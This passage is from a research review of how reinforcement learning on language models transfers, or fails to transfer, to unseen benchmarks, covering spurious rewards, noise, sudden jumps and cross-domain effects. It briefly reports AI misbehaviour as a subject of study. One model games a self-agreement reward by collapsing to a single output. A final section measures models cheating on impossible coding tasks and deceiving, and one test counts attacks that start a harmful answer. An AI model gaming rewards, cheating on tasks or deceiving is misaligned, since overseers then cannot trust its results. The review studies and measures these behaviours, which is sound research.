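Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using synthetic arithmetic problems that the model can't have memorised. They took two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average (4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of answers, and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other). The quality of the rewarded answers can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints trained on the same ones.

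The spread between their runs is just as important. With the first set of answers, the best of the later checkpoint's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Since the average gain across all 16 was 4.5 points, the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. A researcher who ran only the best seed would have reported a gain of 66.5 points from random rewards.

Clay and colleagues propose that the effect of random rewards depends on how narrow the training prompts are. On a narrow set, random rewards make the model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, while on a broad set they gradually erase what it has learned. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved in maths when trained on 100 maths prompts, but when trained on 10,000 varied chat prompts it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, another maths test.

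A narrow set of prompts isn't enough to produce gains, though. An OLMo 3 model trained on 100 maths prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, while its scores on broad knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points. The comparison also changes both the variety and the number of prompts. Clay and colleagues think repetition is part of the cause, but Shao and colleagues got their gains with a much larger set of maths problems.

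Some form of the prior-habit explanation seems the most likely, because it fits both the differences between model families and the gains on synthetic problems. Contamination may still account for part of the effect on MATH-500. The result means that training could raise the score on one unseen benchmark and lower it on another by strengthening a habit that has nothing to do with the reward. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with spurious rewards as a control.

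### When noise is an implausible cause

Defenders of the other views reply that noise can't explain large losses, or shifts in opposite directions that recur when someone repeats the run. How large a change must be to rule out noise depends on the test. On a 30-question test with 32 attempts per question, sampling gives the difference between a base model and its RL version a standard error of 2.3 points. Adding the largest seed variation in *PRIOR*, 3.4 points, gives a total of √(2.3² + 3.4²) = 4.1. Researchers often look at dozens of scores, and a few will differ by two standard errors by chance, so three standard errors, or about 12 points for a single run, is a safer threshold. The threshold rises to about 40 points with one attempt per question, and falls to about 4 for an average over 1,000 questions with eight attempts each and a seed variation of 1 point.

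Repeating the run lowers the threshold, from 12 points to about 8 with three runs. Agreement among the three runs on the direction of the change isn't enough, because noise alone would produce it at least a quarter of the time. Pang and Wang's result exceeds the 8-point threshold, since mixed training raised accuracy on puzzles with changed lengths by an average of 16 points over three runs.

The opposite shifts that Cheng and colleagues found in Qwen and Gemma are harder to explain as measurement error. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 benchmarks, which is close to the seven expected if every change were noise, so the size of the shifts is better evidence. The models' changes differ by 21.9 points on MC-TACO, 17.5 on ToolUse and 16.1 on ACPBench. If seed variation gave each model's change a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the difference between their changes would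 have a standard deviation of 4.8, not counting sampling error, so these three gaps are probably real. The 7.1-point gap on GPQA-Diamond could easily be chance.

Repeated runs would show whether those gaps are noise, but not whether they reflect ability. A scoring program that fails to extract one model's answers will do so in every run. That probably happened when Jin and colleagues' Qwen model scored below chance on GPQA after RL. To rule this out, researchers need to rescore the saved outputs with a second extractor, which requires no new training.

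## Whether gains on unseen benchmarks really arrive in jumps, and what could cause them

Most results so far compare a model's scores before and after training, which can show that a score rose but not whether it rose steadily or all at once. To find out, researchers have to test many checkpoints from the same run, and few have done this on unseen benchmarks. Their curves show late starts, noise and plateaus, but no clear jump on a benchmark far from the training tasks. Sudden jumps do happen on some RL training tasks and during pre-training, so they are at least plausible on unseen benchmarks.

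### Curves from long runs

Cheng and colleagues tested how well early scores predict later ones. They trained two Qwen models, one on maths and the other on maths and code, and fitted two curves to each model's scores up to step 200. These were the S-shaped curve from ScaleRL and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, and compared the new scores with the forecasts.

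The maths scores followed the forecasts. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and ACPBench, the planning test, differed more from the forecasts, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to noise in training. The maths-only model's scores kept rising roughly along the straight line, while the other model's levelled off on most tests, as the S-shaped curve predicts.

A forecast can be poor even when scores improve without a jump. The maths-only model gained about 6 points on LiveCodeBench in 200 steps, compared with 19 on AIME 2024, so the same amount of noise obscures more of the LiveCodeBench trend. Up to step 200, the S-shaped curve accounted for 88% of the variation in LiveCodeBench scores and 98% in AIME 2024 scores.

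The fits do suggest that planning improved later than maths. In the maths-only run, the fitted curve for ACPBench reaches half of its eventual gain at step 137, compared with step 77 for AIME 2024 and step 72 for AIME 2025. By step 50, the fitted curves show a third of the eventual gain on AIME 2024 but only 7% of that on ACPBench, where the fitted score had risen from 54.3% to about 55.5%. Someone looking only at that checkpoint might have concluded that training on maths does nothing for planning, but by step 200 the measured ACPBench score was 66.1%.

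In the run that included code, the halfway points were much closer together, at step 60 for ACPBench and step 55 for AIME 2024, so the benchmark alone doesn't determine the delay. These figures are rough because they come from fitted curves and one run of each kind. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to only five benchmarks, all with rising scores, so the curves don't show whether Qwen's scores on ToolUse and IFEval fell gradually or suddenly.

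The Allen Institute for AI continued a run for much longer but published fewer measurements. After releasing Olmo 3, it resumed the RL run of the 32-billion-parameter Think model for 21 days on 224 GPUs, with more passes over the same data. In an announcement quoted by VentureBeat, the institute reports that the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, gained more than 5 points on AIME, 4 on ZebraLogic, 4 on IFEval and 20 on IFBench. The hosting company FriendliAI reposted the institute's detailed scores, some of which appear here.

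| Benchmark | Before RL | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (maths) | 45.2 | 50.8 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
| AGI Eval English (exam questions) | 87.8 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

The gain on IFBench is the largest but again provides little evidence of transfer, because the RL data included similar constraints. AIME and IFEval are also close to the training tasks. Ettinger and colleagues don't list logic puzzles among those tasks, so the 4.1-point gain on ZebraLogic is the best candidate for transfer in this run. The score on BigBenchHard fell by 1.2 points.

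On both AIME tests and ZebraLogic, the model gained more in the extension than in the original RL stage. The larger gains don't necessarily mean that it improved faster, because the extension lasted 21 days, while all of the original post-training, including SFT and preference tuning, took only about nine. Three scores are too few to tell whether the model improved steadily during the extension or in a jump.

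### Steady learning that looks sudden

A score can seem to jump even if the underlying change is steady, as the transfer equation shows. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies, and only one of them solves a new task. If the model chooses the useful strategy with probability p, the odds of that strategy are p / (1 − p). According to the equation, if training raises the logarithm of these odds by some amount on the training questions, it raises it on the new task by c times that amount, where c is the overlap between the tasks.

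The table tracks two unseen tests as the shift on the training questions grows. It assumes that the model always carries out the useful strategy correctly and initially chooses that strategy half the time on the training questions.

| Shift in log-odds on training questions | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | 50% | 88% | 98.2% | 99.75% | 99.97% |
| Unseen test, starts at 1%, c = 0.8 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 55% | 86% |
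| Unseen test, starts at 20%, c = 0.2 | 20% | 27% | 36% | 45% | 55% |

The second entry for the test that starts at 1% is calculated from its initial log-odds, log(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.6. Adding 0.8 × 2 gives −3.0, which corresponds to about 5%. The same rule produces both tests' scores, yet one seems flat at first and then rises sharply, while the other climbs by 7 to 10 points each time. They differ because a small shift in log-odds changes a score p in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 25 times as large at 50% as at 1%.

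The biggest gain on the first test, from 20% to 55%, comes while the training score moves from 98.2% to 99.75%. That part of the run would look flat on a plot of the reward, so an unseen benchmark could appear to jump after the model had stopped learning.

In a real run, the jump would probably be gentler, because GRPO learns from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and these become rarer as the training score rises. With eight answers per question, about one group in seven contains a wrong answer at a training score of 98.2%, and about one in fifty at 99.75%. Each further shift of 2 would therefore take more steps than the one before, stretching out the steep part of the curve.

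Averaging across questions also hides jumps. Most benchmarks mix questions that start at very different success rates, so jumps on individual questions would come at different times and add up to a smooth rise. The overall score should jump only if the questions depend on the same thing, such as answer format. A model that starts putting its answers where the scoring program looks for them can gain on every question at once.

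All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a change too. Suppose a program must pass ten tests to count as correct, and passes each one independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct programs rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%.

This explanation is still an inference for RL on language models. Cheng and colleagues show that their theory can produce smooth scaling curves, but they don't estimate c from a run. A simple check would be to convert the scores of saved checkpoints to log-odds and plot the unseen test against the training task. If the explanation is right, the apparent jump should become roughly a straight line.

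### Learning before and after the reward levels off

Another possibility is that a model keeps learning something general after it has mastered the training problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, provide some of the best evidence on this because they tested models on other subjects throughout RL. In one set of runs, they trained on only eight problems. They define saturation as the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum, leaving out the last 50 steps of the run.

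The table shows how much each model gained before saturation, and the most it gained afterwards, on a subject outside its training. SCP-Hard is a set of difficult science problems.

| Model | Trained on | Saturation step | Unseen test | Gain before (points) | Largest gain after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Maths | 302 | SCP-Hard | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths | 170 | SCP-Hard | 7.0 | 0.3 |
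| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Maths | 55 | SCP-Hard | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | MATH500 | 25.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | MATH500 | 32.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | MATH500 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | MATH500 | 21.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | MATH500 | 9.1 | 3.8 |

In every run, most of the gain came before the training reward saturated. Even the small later gains are probably overestimated, because each one uses the best of many noisy scores. Some of the earlier gains may not come from transfer of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH500 after training on graph puzzles, almost exactly the gain Shao and colleagues got from the same model with a coin toss as the reward.

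Rahman and colleagues argue that a long climb in reward before saturation allows a model to generalise. When trained on maths, the Llama model reached its maximum reward fastest and improved least on science. According to a language model used as a judge, Llama often gave correct answers that its written reasoning did not support, which suggests that it was memorising. The researchers then pre-trained a Llama base model on a further 52 billion tokens of maths text, followed by SFT on worked reasoning. During RL, this model's reward climbed for longer and its science score improved more. This shows that the starting model affects both the pace of learning and the transfer, but not that slow learning itself causes transfer.

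Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found larger late gains in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem, copied 128 times in each batch. Accuracy on that problem was close to 100% before step 100, but the average score on six maths tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training problem had turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test questions stayed readable.

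A model can keep learning from a problem it has already mastered. If it is right 99% of the time, a group of eight answers still has an 8% chance of containing a mistake, so about ten of the 128 groups in a batch still give it something to learn from. Wang and colleagues found that the part of the objective that uses advantages produces most of the improvement. They see this as a difference from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, succeeds on new data. Grokking depends heavily on regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

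Some of the improvement has little to do with getting better at solving problems. Training the same model with a bonus for varied answers and no reward for correct ones raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues also found that much of the gain from some training problems came from fixing the format of the answers.

The late gains on maths tests built up over more than a thousand steps. Outside maths, Wang and colleagues report scores only for selected checkpoints. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, training on one maths problem raised the score from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. In the run on 1,209 problems, maths test scores stopped improving around step 1,000, although training accuracy had not levelled off by step 2,000. Test scores can therefore stop rising before or after the training reward does.

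The most abrupt changes in these experiments are drops in performance. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for agreeing with its own most common answer to science questions, its test scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The model had begun to converge on a single output, which earns full agreement whether or not it is correct.

### A method discovered late

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest upward jump in an RL run. Its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to describe the factory in a programming language invented for the experiment. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none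 of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

When Sun and colleagues used RL to reward only fully correct programs, the model never earned a reward and so did not improve. They then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. From a checkpoint of that run, they switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the final model could solve all 100 test puzzles from the same family.

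GRPO's sampling can explain both the wait and the jump. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 answers each. If 0.1% of the answers are correct, fewer than one of the 48 groups contains a correct answer on average. At 1%, about seven groups do, and at 10%, about 39. Reinforcing correct answers makes them more common, so later steps have more of them to reinforce. When Sun and colleagues saved correct answers and added them to later groups, the jump came earlier, which fits this account.

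The curve doesn't show whether the model found the method by luck at one moment or slowly became more likely to use it. An increase in that likelihood from 0.01% to 1% would look flat on an ordinary plot. Repeating the run many times would help distinguish the two, because a lucky discovery should come at very different steps in different runs.

The training reward itself jumps, so anyone watching the run would notice. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but in the usual form of grokking, training accuracy is high long before accuracy on new data jumps. Their puzzles also all came from one family and needed a similar method. They point out that in a broad mixture of problems, easier items would hide a jump like this in the average.

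Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a jump on unseen tasks. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside containers. Near step 200, the share of correct programs on the training problems jumped to about 70%. After 300 steps, the model solved 50–75% of somewhat harder problems, 15–50% of medium ones and less than 10% of hard ones. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before RL. It still failed on unusual cases, such as a ball that repeats exactly the same path.

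Sun and colleagues report these out-of-distribution scores only before and after training. The scores probably jumped when the training score did, since a working simulator helps with both, but confirming this would require scores from checkpoints during training.

A late discovery also seems to depend on related practice. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on one of two other puzzle families that were about equally difficult, before moving it to the tape-pattern puzzles. Practice at matching colour patterns led to near-complete success, while practice at treating the colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, even partial credit never led to a fully correct program. Training on maths didn't help with the bouncing balls either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen scored 11.4% on such problems before the maths training and 11.2% after it.

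### Changes in the model's internal features

If the internal features a model relies on keep changing during RL, its scores on unseen tasks might change suddenly. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked these features in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two Qwen and one Llama. They used a sparse crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder to describe the activations of two models with one shared list of features. At five points in training, they compared each model with its base and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model.

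Many of the top features stayed the same from early in SFT, whereas neighbouring checkpoints in RL had almost no top features in common until near the end of training. Shi and colleagues suggest that RL explores many features before it converges on some of them.

The turnover in RL's top 50 features may be smaller than it looks. RL created few features strongly specific to the trained model, which means many of the top 50 may have been nearly tied, and small differences could have reshuffled the list. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that features from separately trained crosscoders don't necessarily correspond. But the large overlap under SFT suggests that the features did match to some extent.

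They also tested which features matter in the finished models. They picked questions outside maths that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not, and found a small set of features that were more active in the RL model across all five benchmarks. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, and forcing them on in the base models led those models to answer 12% to 56% correctly.

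This is good evidence that the features affect the answers, though some may have more to do with answering multiple-choice questions than with reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, one base model scored 20.1%, about what guessing among five options would give, and RL raised its score to 50.5%. Shi and colleagues didn't match the turnover between checkpoints to changes in benchmark scores, so its role in sudden gains or losses is a guess.

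### Sudden reversals in pre-training

Scores can change sharply during pre-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of many checkpoints from two open model families, Olmo 3 and Apertus. In one test, the prompt contains simple sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that breaks the pattern. A model can either continue the pattern or do the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

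Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping" and found it in several other kinds of test. In one, the model read scattered facts about a historical figure. From about 2 trillion training tokens onwards, it could reliably name the person, but its accuracy on questions that required it to use that identity swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

They ruled out several ordinary explanations:

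- **Noise:** the arithmetic test has 494 questions, and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable at the same checkpoints.
- **Scoring:** they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model couldn't fail by writing an answer in the wrong format. The swings also appeared when they measured the gap between those probabilities instead of counting correct answers.
- **Unstable optimisation:** one more training step barely changed the results, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

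The hops may still be less sudden than they look. Neighbouring checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, and if a single step barely changes the model, each hop must have happened over many steps between checkpoints. By comparison, each of Cheng and colleagues' extended RL runs produced at most 47 billion tokens over all 350 steps, and probably far fewer.

Wen and colleagues think that general methods compete with simpler habits for space in the network, and that the latest training data can shift the model from one to the other. In a small experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on data from parts of the original run that had favoured either copying the pattern or doing the arithmetic. The model moved steadily toward whichever behaviour the data had favoured, while randomly chosen data still produced jumps.

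A checkpoint that did badly on one test often did well on another. Checkpoints' scores on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, had a correlation of only 0.43 when the prompt reversed the usual labels, so that "negative" meant a good review. In an earlier web version, Wen and colleagues reported a correlation below 0.1 between sentiment and topic tests. Rewording the questions in one dataset made little difference, so the hops depend on features of the task other than its wording.

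These differences may last through post-training. Wen and colleagues chose a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on maths, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA and the second 29.8%. After general post-training, the first resisted 53% of attacks that start a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the second 21%.

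The gap on GPQA is suggestive but not large. With one answer per question, it would be about 1.4 standard errors on the 198-question Diamond set and 2.1 on the full 448-question set. The maths training also used SFT rather than RL. Wen and colleagues say in the earlier version that they tried RL from the base model, but its reasoning quickly became very short. But Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with RL directly from its base model, so a similar comparison with RL should be possible.

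We therefore do not know whether models hop in this way during RL. A more immediate implication is that two RL runs could transfer differently because they began from different checkpoints, even if ordinary benchmarks showed no difference between those checkpoints. Similarly, Jin and colleagues found that RL raised scores when it started from some SFT checkpoints and lowered them when it started from others.

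### Which causes have direct evidence in RL

| Possible cause | Evidence from RL runs | Evidence on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady shift that looks sudden | Inferred from theory | Late rise on ACPBench fits, but has other possible causes |
| Learning after the reward levels off | Direct | Small gains in other subjects, larger ones on maths tests |
| Late discovery of a method | Direct | Large gains on related tasks, timing not measured |
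| Turnover of internal features | Direct for the turnover | No measured link to jumps in scores |
| Mode-hopping | None | Shown in pre-training only |

Of the possible causes of real upward jumps, late discovery has the strongest evidence. It should matter most where the base model almost never succeeds and one method solves most of the questions. Broad tests such as MMLU-Pro don't meet those conditions, because they cover many subjects and the model can already answer some of the questions. If the score on such a test jumps between two checkpoints, a change in how the model formats its answers is a more likely explanation than a new method.

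## Whether a gain on one unseen benchmark predicts a gain on another

Developers can't test a model on everything, so they run a few benchmarks and treat gains on those as a sign of wider improvement. This works only if scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. Maths and coding scores often do, at least in the open models researchers have studied. Many other pairs of scores are nearly independent, and some move in opposite directions during the same training run.

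### Eighteen models and three controlled runs

Hu and colleagues compared 18 open models with their base models and reported how each model's accuracy changed in the subjects it was trained on and in all other subjects. Ten models improved in their training subjects, but only four of those also improved elsewhere. Of the eight that got worse in their training subjects, two improved elsewhere. Across all 18, the correlation between the two changes is only 0.08, so a model's change in its training subjects is almost no help in predicting its change elsewhere.

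These models differ in base model, training data and algorithm, which could hide a real relationship. But results also vary within the Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder family, which was trained on coding.

| Parameters | Change in coding (points) | Change in other subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| 7 billion | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

Changes this large probably come partly from models learning or losing the answer format. The same problem affects the knowledge-heavy tests. After RL on financial problems, Fino1-8B's score fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe". Guessing would score far more than 3.3%, so most of the base model's answers were unusable, and the drop doesn't measure a change in medical knowledge.

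Hu and colleagues explain their results by grouping subjects according to the reasoning they require. They call maths and code "structured" because solutions follow fixed logical steps in an exact notation. They call law, finance and medicine "unstructured" because these require broad knowledge, interpretation and judgement about incomplete information. Models trained only on maths gained 2.2 points in maths and 4.8 in code, while models trained only on code gained 9.5 in code and 15.4 in maths. Models trained on either or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-heavy tests.

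To remove the differences between developers, they then trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single field.

| Trained on | Maths tests | Code tests | Knowledge-heavy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Code | Less consistent | Rose | Fell |
| Knowledge-heavy subjects | Rose | About the same | Fell |

Scores on knowledge-heavy tests fell even in the model trained on such subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects are too varied to share a method. They also suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the elements of structured reasoning, which would explain the gain in maths. A simpler explanation is that this model's maths scores rise after several kinds of training, while its knowledge scores do not. If so, a gain in maths would be weak evidence of general improvement.

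They also repeated the maths training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and with a different base model, and conclude that weak transfer comes from RL itself. In all three versions, the model gained about 5 points more in maths than in other subjects. But the score in other subjects fell by 1.8 points in the Qwen-based model and rose by 1.4 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and both changes were statistically significant. So one could predict the gap between maths and other subjects, but not whether the other subjects would improve. This resembles the opposite shifts in Qwen and Gemma.

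### Subjects that improve after training on something else

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry across six subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Maths, code and science scores readily improved after training on other subjects, but logic, simulation and table-reading scores improved meaningfully only after training on the same subject. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes.

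In the simulation tasks, the model reads a short program and predicts its output, or identifies an input that would produce a given output. Training on coding problems did not help much with these tasks, even though they seem close to coding, so similarity of subject is again a poor predictor of which benchmarks will improve together.

Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pre-training, which covers maths, code and science heavily. If so, scores in these subjects rise together because the base model already has the skills and many kinds of RL bring them out, even if training on maths teaches the model no science. A developer who saw gains in all three would then have little reason to expect a gain on logic puzzles.

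This explanation fits the results, but Cheng and colleagues infer the models' exposure from the subject and don't vary the pre-training data. Qwen2.5 may also be a special case, because maths scores in its model family rose even with random rewards. To limit the effect of format learning, Cheng and colleagues trained each model until its validation accuracy levelled off. They also tested it on 13 tasks every 10 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best average. Selecting the checkpoint on these tasks slightly inflates the results and means that none of the 13 was strictly unseen.

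Selecting training problems by difficulty raised scores in the subject the model trained on but reduced transfer to other subjects. A team that judged the change only by scores in the training subject would have adopted it without noticing the reduced transfer.

### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems in maths

Scores on two tests can diverge even when both cover the same mathematical topic. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated the maths problems in *OMEGA* from 40 templates, which let them control how each test differed from the training problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time.

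| What the test changes | Practised in training | Tested afterwards | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Counting rectangles in an octagon | Counting them in a 12-sided polygon | Clear gains at moderate difficulty, few on the hardest problems |
| Combination of skills | Common factors of whole numbers; roots of polynomials | Common factors of polynomials | Gains mostly below 6 points |
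| Method | Counting words case by case | Counting all words, then subtracting the invalid ones | Little or no gain, often 0% correct |

On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, RL raised accuracy from 30% to 91% at the difficulty used in training, and the model reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, RL raised accuracy by 31 points at the training difficulty but only 8 points on harder problems. On the hardest common-factor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even when training included problems just one level easier.

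The zebra result is compatible with the finding that models need logic training data to improve at logic. RL on zebra puzzles improved performance on harder ones, while RL on other subjects helped little with logic.

Success at two separate skills poorly predicted success at combining them. For example, accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose from 13% to 69%, but scores on tests that combined the skills barely changed. When Sun and colleagues varied the pairs of skills, closely related pairs produced gains of 7.5 to 15 points, and replacing one or both skills with a less related one sharply reduced or removed the gain.

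Scores moved in opposite directions most clearly on problems about the rank of a matrix, the number of its rows that don't depend on one another. Accuracy rose by 56 points on problems that the practised method could solve. On problems designed to need a different method, it fell by 30 points, from 70%. The strategy view predicts this result if training strengthened one method and weakened another that the model already used well.

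These were small runs on one type of model, and models learn some methods only after hundreds of steps without visible progress. More training might therefore improve scores on the combined tests, but it would be less likely to reverse the decline on matrix problems if the reward kept favouring the old method.

### Agents trained in one environment

When agents, which act over many steps, are trained in one environment, their scores in other environments can fall together. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the other three. WebShop is an online shop, ALFWorld involves household tasks, SciWorld involves laboratory experiments, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. The base model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first used SFT on attempts from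 every environment except Sokoban.

Each run was repeated with three seeds, and the last four checkpoints were averaged. The last column of the table compares the combined success rate in the other three environments before and after RL.

| Trained in | Text per state (characters) | Average steps per attempt | Gain in that environment (points) | Success kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 91% |
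| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 86% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 74% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 71% |

All 12 scores in the other environments fell, even where the environments were similar on the surface. SciWorld requires much the same kind of actions as ALFWorld, but training in ALFWorld cut success in SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, a larger loss than training in Sokoban or WebShop caused.

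Liu and colleagues connect better retention with the amount of information in each state of the training environment and with the environment's planning complexity. They measure information by the length of the text the agent reads, and planning complexity by the average number of steps per attempt.

The second measure depends heavily on how often the model fails, because every failed attempt counts as the maximum of 50 steps. The starting model solved about 14% of Sokoban puzzles, so failures account for about 43 of the 44 steps in its average. Its successful attempts must have taken only about seven steps, compared with about 13 in ALFWorld. The measure therefore mainly shows that training in environments where the model often failed at first did less harm to its performance in other environments.

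Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the Sokoban run to test whether Sokoban did less damage because the model learned less there. The gain in Sokoban rose to 68 points, more than the model had gained in ALFWorld, but the training still did less damage to performance in the other environments. With only four environments, though, many other features could explain the ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

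They have stronger evidence for the first feature, because they changed it directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text, such as a description of a wall's colour, to what the agent read. According to the success rates they report, this raised combined success in the other environments by 6% to 33% in all six comparisons, though three of the percentages in the paper are higher than those rates imply. But in the two comparisons that tested Sokoban without the earlier SFT, success in Sokoban fell while success in the other environment rose.

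The SFT stage before RL also affected which scores fell together. After RL in Sokoban, success in WebShop dropped by 56% without the SFT stage and by 11% with it. After RL in WebShop, success in Sokoban, which the SFT data did not cover, rose slightly without the SFT stage and fell by 36% with it.

### Honesty, cheating and other behaviour

Some behaviours seem to transfer more widely than skills do. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Conversations designed to test these traits made up 5% of the RL data, and the company's standard mixture made up the rest. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone with the same compute.

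They evaluated both models on 53 other tests, which covered deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health advice. The model with the trait data did better on 44 of them, and 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 points.

In a more demanding version, all the trait conversations were about health. The model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On a test of whether models cheat when a coding task is impossible, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote on OpenAI's blog that this transfer from health was initially surprising.

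The reward seems to matter more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. This is good evidence that many of these tests depend on something in common that RL can strengthen.

Existing models' scores on different alignment tests are only loosely related. Across a range of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the rank correlation between pairs of alignment tests averaged 0.107. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two tests with that correlation would rank a pair of models in the same order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A few pairs of tests are much more strongly correlated. The combined trait score had a correlation of 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy, but this was the highest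 of dozens of correlations, so it is likely to be an overestimate.

Scores on two benchmarks can be weakly correlated across released models because the models differ in many ways at once, and those differences can raise one score while lowering the other. A single training change, such as rewarding honesty, can still raise several related scores together. A developer therefore needs to know what caused a gain to judge whether it will extend to another test. A higher score on a deception test is more likely to extend to other honesty tests if it came from rewarding honest answers than if it came from rewarding refusals.

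Refusals increased in the trait-trained model, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But they don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered.

Gains were smaller on the 16 tests built from real user traffic, averaging 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Software engineering also improved, from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. Conversations about honesty and caution are an unlikely cause of such a large gain in programming, so one run may have gone better than the other. The reported error bars cover variation between test samples, not between training runs. But the health-only run also produced broad gains, so luck in one run can't easily explain the whole result.

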